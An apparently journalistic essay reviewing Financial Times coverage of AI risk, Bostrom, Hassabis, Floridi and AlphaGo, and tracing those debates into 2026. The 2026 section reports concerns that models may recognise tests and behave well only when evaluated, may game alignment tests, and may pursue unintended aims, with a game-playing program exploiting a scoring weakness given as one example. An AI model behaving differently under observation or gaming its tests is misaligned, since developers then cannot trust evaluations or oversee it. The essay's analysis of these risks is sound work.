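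The signatories wrote that AI research was progressing steadily and that its benefits could be huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. They asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", an aim they summed up as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". That requirement is close to the control problem, but it applies to any AI system, including ones much less capable than people. The signatories attached a list of research topics in law, ethics and economics as well as computer science.

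The letter's darkest phrase is "potential pitfalls". It doesn't mention superintelligence or human extinction, and it contains no call to slow down or regulate AI research.

The FT carried Tim Bradshaw's report on 12 January under the headline "Scientists and investors warn on AI". Only the headline is free to read, so comparison with the letter is limited. The signatories had recommended research, and "warn" is a stronger word than "recommend". But the FT did not mention killer robots or a threat to humanity in the headline. A news report from the same day, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), had a headline closer to the letter, though its first sentence described the signatories as trying "to prevent dangers to society" and it appeared below a photograph of a humanoid robot.

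### Did the press exaggerate?

Popular Science accused journalists of lying about the letter. Its main targets were the BBC and the technology site CNET, which had interviewed nobody who worked on the letter and had presented it as a call to protect humanity from machines. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had helped to write it, said that he and his colleagues wanted to calm the press. To them, an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry". He was more concerned about systems that achieve their goals in ways nobody anticipated, such as a mortgage company's software that breaks privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data.

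The complaint is fair about the letter's text but too harsh about the story as a whole. The research document accompanying the letter had a section on superintelligence. Within days, Musk gave FLI $10 million for research and said in a video that civilisation might not recover from some possible outcomes. Popular Science added an update admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in the subject. Brundage reports that $1.5 million of the money was to go to a centre led by Bostrom. Journalists who connected the letter with fears of extinction were describing the motives of some of the people behind it, though not what the signatories had agreed to say.

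A six-word headline is not enough to judge the FT's coverage either way. The paper was not among the 13 outlets that FLI listed as a sample of the coverage in Galef (2015), *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The Hawking article is slightly better evidence. Popular Science complained that reporters kept quoting Musk and Hawking, neither of whom was an AI researcher, and the FT did publish Hawking's views. But it had spoken to him itself, and "dire" is a fair description of a prediction of near-certain catastrophe.

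### John Thornhill's profile of Bostrom

The longest surviving FT article on the subject is John Thornhill's profile of Nick Bostrom, published on 14 July 2016. Thornhill opens with mass extinctions and asks whether humans could be next. Bostrom began more cheerfully, telling him it would be "a tragedy" if people never developed superintelligence, which might compress 40,000 years of human invention into a short time. He wanted the transition to go well because he thought there would be only one chance.

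Bostrom divided his critics into those who thought the control problem would be easy or would never arise, and those who thought it was impossible to solve. Both groups concluded there was no point in working on it now. He believed it might be difficult but solvable if enough mathematically talented people started early. He said his recommendations would be the same whether the risk was 1 per cent or 80 per cent.

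Some arithmetic supports him. The world had about 7.4 billion people in 2016, so a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 74 million deaths on average. Research that removed a hundredth of that risk would save 740,000 lives on average, and Bostrom would also count all the people who might live in future. However, this assumes that early research helps, which is hard to know before anyone has built the machines. The argument also works only for cheap measures. Halting AI development would be enormously expensive, so whether governments should do it depends heavily on whether the risk is 1 per cent or 80 per cent.

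An Oxford colleague of Bostrom's left superintelligence out of the top ten threats and called it "a second half of the 21st century problem". Thornhill withheld the name because the colleague did not want to criticise Bostrom publicly, so readers couldn't weigh the academic's expertise. The profile also doesn't list the ten threats. The ranking still matters, even if Bostrom is right that the risk deserves some work, because money spent on one danger is not available for another. The date matters less, since if the control problem takes forty years to solve, work on a danger in 2060 would need to start by 2020.

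The profile's weakest part is its explanation of the control problem. Thornhill described the problem as ensuring that computers "do not acquire a mind of their own", then turned to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The danger Bostrom fears can come from a machine that does exactly what people told it to do, like Armstrong's machine with the concrete coffins. The machine doesn't have to rebel or develop a will that nobody gave it.

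Thornhill also misreported the source of a forecast. He wrote that Nils Nilsson, an American computer scientist, had surveyed many of the world's top AI researchers and estimated from their answers a 10 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2100. The figures are right, but in *Superintelligence* they are Nilsson's own opinion, given in an interview. Bostrom reported the surveys separately, and their combined median dates for the same probabilities were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The FT's version therefore made the experts' date for a 50 per cent chance look ten years later than it was, and their date for a 90 per cent chance 25 years later.

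Bostrom warned that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative. He thought the respondents were too sure that human-level machines would arrive this century, but he expected superintelligence to follow those machines sooner than the respondents did. They gave a 75 per cent chance that it would come within 30 years. Thirty years from 2040 is 2070, so the anonymous sceptic's date was quite compatible with the surveys.

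The conversation then turned to who should control the technology. Some academics worried that private companies were doing too much of the best research, but Bostrom worried more about openness. Musk and other technology investors had set up OpenAI the year before as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish their work and share their patents. Bostrom liked the non-profit structure and the aim of benefiting everyone, but he had recently written a paper on the dangers of publishing too much. Less scrupulous developers might use the results to get ahead and skip safety measures, and dictators might use them for surveillance and to protect themselves against revolt. He pointed out that nobody he knew wanted to publish the software for lethal autonomous weapons.

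His two worries conflict, because secrecy keeps a dangerous method from reckless people but also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a company is being reckless itself.

Bostrom was more cautious than Musk about regulation. He thought it would be "premature" to regulate advanced AI in 2016, though he saw a useful role for governments in self-driving cars, data privacy and surveillance. This fits his view that researchers didn't yet understand how to predict and control advanced systems, since a regulator would have had little to require.

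### The control problem in 2026

The control problem remains unsolved, but companies now have to make detailed arguments about it for systems they already use. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, devotes the longest argument in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities hidden from its tests, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all situations without the company knowing. It expected monitoring and other safeguards to deal with most of the remaining risk. It also admitted that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

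METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, but it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions.

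AI's limited ability should give little reassurance to anyone who takes Bostrom seriously. That protection weakens as models improve, and the problem he describes concerns machines more capable than people.

Self-improvement has also become a practical matter. AI already "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI development tasks, according to a list of criticisms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In November, after a separate assessment with much fuller access to the company's data, METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

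Researchers still have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or just better at the tests. After a series of misalignment incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

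## How did sceptics and DeepMind answer, and what did AlphaGo change?

Murad Ahmed began his 2015 lunch interview with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, by asking whether Hassabis's work would lead to human extinction. Hassabis thought it was far too early to worry. A year later the philosopher Luciano Floridi told FT readers they had nothing to fear. Two days after Floridi's article, DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over the Go professional Fan Hui.

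### Lunch with Demis Hassabis

Hassabis told the Financial Times that he wanted to build "general" AI, which would take in unsorted information from its surroundings and make its own decisions. He thought this was possible because "with the brain, there isn't anything non-computable".

Ahmed took him to mean that the brain is a computer like any other, and that even consciousness may be a kind of software. That reading goes further than the remark. If everything the brain does is computable, some program could match its behaviour, but it doesn't follow that anybody knows how to write that program or that it would be conscious.

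Hassabis said the danger was "very, very far in the future" compared with programs that played Pong. He expected researchers to learn much more over the next four to ten years about what such systems do and how to give them the right goals.

Hassabis now thinks that such a system, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), is only a few years away. In a Stanford talk that McDowell (2026) published in June, he predicted it would arrive in 2030, give or take a year. He expected people to look back and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", where the singularity is the new era that AGI would begin.

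If he is right, "very, very far" will have meant about fifteen years. The phrase fairly described the gap between Pong and AGI, but it offered little comfort to anyone who thought the control problem might take decades to solve. His expectation about understanding has proved less accurate, since he told the Stanford audience that progress was running ahead of understanding and that leading scientists would not agree on even a short list of safety checks.

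### The ethics board

Ahmed also asked whether DeepMind would have kept better control of its technology by staying independent. Hassabis answered that he couldn't build AI and a multibillion-dollar company at the same time. Before selling to Google he had pushed for safeguards, including an ethics board that would decide how people could use DeepMind's technology and would rule out military uses. He was interviewing philosophers and other experts for the board but wouldn't name them.

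Google did not announce who sat on the board, so outsiders could not check its work. The only specific restriction that Hassabis had described to Ahmed, a limit on military uses, did not last. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, another Google executive, defended the new principles in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

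At Stanford, Hassabis said one company's good intentions may not be enough because AI companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe but a company that takes longer over safety falls behind those that don't. He would have preferred to build AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it had taken ten years longer. He now wants governments to step in with light rules they can change quickly.

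### Luciano Floridi's case against fear

Floridi (2016) answered Elon Musk's warnings in a guest article published on 25 January, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*. Like Bostrom, he was a professor at Oxford.

Floridi began with the Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules, and can calculate anything an ordinary computer can. He wrote that such a machine has no understanding, consciousness or intuition. IBM's Deep Blue and Watson were both versions of it, so in his view neither had even a mouse's intelligence.

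Hassabis also reasoned from what computers can calculate, and reached the opposite conclusion. Turing's model doesn't settle the disagreement, because it defines what machines can compute and leaves open whether computing can amount to understanding. Floridi gave no argument on that point, though the philosopher John Searle had made a famous one in 1980. Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese, and concluded that following rules isn't understanding. But the man's answers are still good, so even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't show any limit on what a machine can do.

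Floridi then attacked forecasts based on Moore's Law, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that AI would escape human comprehension and control by 2045. He wrote that computing power is not intelligence, and that his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, might clean better every year but would never book itself a holiday with his credit card. He was right that making a vacuum cleaner faster does not give it other abilities. But researchers have since found that training a language model with more data and computing power improves it at many tasks at once, so computing power is one of the ingredients of general ability.

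His boldest claim was that existing systems were no more a step towards full AI than climbing a tree is a step towards the moon. He argued that these systems succeed because people arrange the world to suit them, as carmakers build factories around their robots. This describes Deep Blue well, but it was a poor guide to the neural networks of 2016, whose descendants can work with text and websites that people made for other people.

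### Floridi's examples in 2026

Floridi cited the Turing test as evidence that machines weren't getting closer. In the test, a judge questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell which is which. Floridi wrote that the machine passes if the judge can't tell the difference 70 per cent of the time. In his 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing instead predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have at most a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. A machine would fulfil that forecast by fooling the judge 30 per cent of the time, but Turing didn't intend it as a pass mark.

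The forecast failed, as Floridi said. Eric Schmidt of Google expected a machine to pass the test by 2018, which was also too early. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges talk to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular personality, judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time, well above Turing's figure. Floridi had complained that programs still used tricks from the 1960s. In this study, judges took ELIZA, a program from that decade, for the human 23 per cent of the time.

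Another of his examples came from the 2015 Loebner Prize, a yearly Turing test competition. A judge asked what was too small if a car couldn't fit in a parking space "because it was too small". Grammar alone doesn't give the answer, because "it" could be the car or the space. The program that won the consolation prize replied that it wasn't a walking encyclopaedia. By 2019 several language models were scoring above 90 per cent on a standard set of such puzzles, and five researchers later published a survey titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

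Although the Roomba still can't book a holiday, in January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that made bookings on ordinary websites and asked its user to take over for the payment details.

### Does danger require understanding?

None of these results proves that the machines understand anything, and Floridi could accept all of them. But it doesn't follow that machines that understand nothing are nothing to fear, and Ahmed's interview contains a counterexample. DeepMind's program learned to play a boxing game by cornering its opponent and hitting it until it gave in. Hassabis told an amused audience that it "ruthlessly exploits the weakness in the system it has found". The program had found an effective way to score points, without malice or any idea what boxing was.

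Quartz's *It's not a human move*, written during AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, described the classic fear of AI as one that doesn't require the machine to be sentient or malicious. Consciousness would matter much more to how people ought to treat such a machine than to whether it is safe.

Floridi was more convincing about priorities. He thought people should worry about their own design mistakes and misuse of technology, which were already doing harm. But that is a reason to work on those problems as well as on dangerous machines, many of which would result from design mistakes.

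He has largely kept to his position. In a 2023 paper he described AI as "agency without intelligence", meaning that it can act successfully without understanding. The description is careful, but in giving it he concedes most of what someone would need to argue that AI is dangerous. He also signed an open letter from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, which said that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity". According to PC Gamer's *AI will be a 'transformative force for good' says expert-signed open letter*, the memo-length letter had more than 1,300 signatories. They expected AI to do good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right", a condition most people who fear AI would accept.

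### How AlphaGo worked

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. A chess player has about 35 possible moves each turn and a Go player about 250, according to the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2016). A player looking four moves ahead would therefore have to consider about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. It is also hard to tell who is winning, since every stone is worth the same.

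AlphaGo used a neural network to address each of these difficulties. Its policy network gave every possible move a probability, so the program could concentrate on the few that looked promising. If it considers five moves a turn, looking four moves ahead involves only 625 sequences. Its value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, which reduced the need to play every sequence to the end. In the BBC's *Google achieves AI 'breakthrough' by beating Go champion*, Hassabis explained that the program first studied human games and then played millions of games against versions of itself.

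AlphaGo planned its moves using Monte Carlo tree search. For each move it considered, it recorded the average result (Q), the policy network's probability (P) and the number of times it had tried the move (N). It repeatedly explored the move with the highest value of Q + c × P × √T/(1 + N), where c is a constant and T is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. This favoured moves that had gone well and promising ones it had rarely tried. Whenever it reached a new position, it estimated the winner using the value network and a quick simulated game, then updated the averages for the moves that led there. When the search ended, it played the move it had explored most.

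Ahmed's FT video and the paper's profile of Hassabis both contrasted this with Deep Blue, which they said analysed every outcome of every move. No computer can do that for chess either. Like AlphaGo, Deep Blue searched selectively and used rules to judge positions, but its programmers largely wrote those rules by hand, while AlphaGo learned its own from games.

### The matches and the FT's coverage

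| Opponent | Date | Result | Opponent's standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui | October 2015 | 5–0 | European champion, about 507th in the world |
| Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 4–1 | Leading player of the previous decade, ranked fourth |
| Ke Jie | May 2017 | 3–0 | Ranked first |

The FT reported the win over Fan on 27 January 2016 as "Google computer triumphs in complex board game battle". Tingroom's *谷歌机器击败华裔围棋冠军樊麾* is probably a copy of that report, though the site doesn't name its source. In it, Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, said he had expected to wait at least five to ten years for a program that could beat the top players. Fan was well below that level. Gleiser's *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?* gives Fan's world ranking as 507th and calls the jump from Fan to Lee "very impressive".

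Lee lost the first three games in Seoul. After the second, he said he had never felt ahead during it, according to Kekenet's *人机围棋对弈第二回合 AlphaGo再次胜出* (2016), which is probably another FT report. He won the fourth with a brilliant 78th move, after which AlphaGo made a mistake. AlphaGo won the fifth after 280 moves, and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, called that game close until the very end.

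The FT ran a leader, "Today a board game; tomorrow the world", on 10 March and an article about machine and human intelligence on 21 March. The article's print headline was "Machines use their own intelligence not ours", according to the British Go Association. Only the headlines of the two pieces are free to read.

The profile of Hassabis survives in full under the Chinese title *AlphaGo背后的人脑* ("The human brain behind AlphaGo"). Its text fits "Master of the new machine age", which the FT printed on 12 March. The writer claimed that because DeepMind could set its programs to other games and tasks, their intelligence was "general, not specific", and that this AI "thinks" like humans do. This confuses a general method with a general machine. DeepMind could train a similar network for another task, but the AlphaGo that beat Lee could only play Go. The profile's best line came from Hermann Hauser,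 a computer scientist and entrepreneur, who found it curious that a computer could be world champion at Go when none could physically move the pieces.

The FT repeatedly called Lee "the world champion", including in its headline on the first game. This was wrong if it meant the reigning champion, because Go has several international tournaments and no single world title. Lee had won 14 world titles, but Science and Technology Daily identified Ke Jie as the current number one, and Gulf News' *Master of Go, but can it win elsewhere?* ranked Lee fourth. Hassabis's description of Lee as "the best Go player of the last decade" was easier to defend. The FT also used "grandmaster", a term borrowed loosely from chess, but this did not overstate the result. Calling Lee the world champion made the match look more conclusive than it was, since Ke still believed he could beat AlphaGo.

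### What did a win at Go show?

Nick Bostrom told Thornhill in July 2016 that AI had advanced more quickly since 2014 than most people had expected. As an example, Thornhill said that when *Superintelligence* came out, AI was predicted to take a decade to beat the best human Go player. In the book, Bostrom had extrapolated that if Go programs kept improving by about one grade a year, they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

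The win showed that such extrapolations can fail when someone finds a better method. It also showed that a program could learn to make judgements that even experts struggle to explain. This seriously challenged Floridi's claim that computers have no intuitions, at least if intuition means judging well without reasoning step by step.

AlphaGo's success was much weaker evidence about when general AI would arrive. Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and no hidden information, and a computer can play it against itself as often as necessary. Few jobs share these features. AlphaGo also learned slowly, needing millions of practice games where a human expert needs thousands, Hassabis said in the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016). An AI researcher writing in The Conversation's *Evolving our way to artificial intelligence* was impressed by the result but thought it "still not a big step"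 towards the thinking machines of films.

Hassabis now says that AlphaGo was perhaps the start of the modern AI era. He also says the one scientific surprise of the past fifteen years was how well transformers, the networks behind today's language models, learned language from the internet without acting in the world. That suggests both sides in 2016 missed something. Neural networks did lead towards general systems, but those systems learned mainly from human writing, and mastering board games was not enough to produce them.

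### Ke Jie and AI for science

The FT's report on the first game against Ke Jie was largely about business and politics. China still blocked Google's search engine, and the match near Shanghai was Google's biggest public event with the Chinese government since it left the country's search market seven years earlier. Yet the authorities banned live streaming of the game, for unclear reasons. Tingclass' *AlphaGo轻松击败围棋世界冠军柯洁* (2017), a copy of the report, quotes a fan who complained of having to get around China's internet controls to watch a Chinese master play a Chinese game.

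The game lasted 289 moves and about four and a half hours, according to South China Morning Post's *AlphaGo vanquishes world's top Go player, marking AI's superiority over human mind*, although the FT called it "surprisingly short". Ke said AlphaGo was "like God" and conceded that he would never beat it. Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo 的下一步*, announced that this would be AlphaGo's last competition.

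A month earlier, Hassabis had set out his next aims in the FT article *The mind in the machine*, of which only the opening is free to read. In that opening, he called the scientific method perhaps the most powerful idea people have ever had, but warned that climate change, the economy and Alzheimer's disease were too complex for even the best scientists to master fully.

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games and beat an earlier version 100–0. Hassabis named predicting the shapes of proteins as a promising next use, according to Tingclass' *AlphaGo Zero自学成才,轻易击败上一代AlphaGo* (2017). DeepMind later did this with AlphaFold, which learned from about 150,000 known protein structures, and published some 200 million predicted structures. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that three million researchers use them.

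Proteins suited DeepMind's methods because there was a clear way to score each answer, but data was scarcer. Hassabis said that 150,000 structures was very little for a machine-learning system, and that most people had expected to wait at least another 10 or 20 years for enough data and the right algorithms. An economy has no clear score and can't be replayed a million times. Hassabis said in 2026 that there should be twenty AlphaFolds by now, and that AI's supporters should stop talking about curing cancer "and actually cure cancer".
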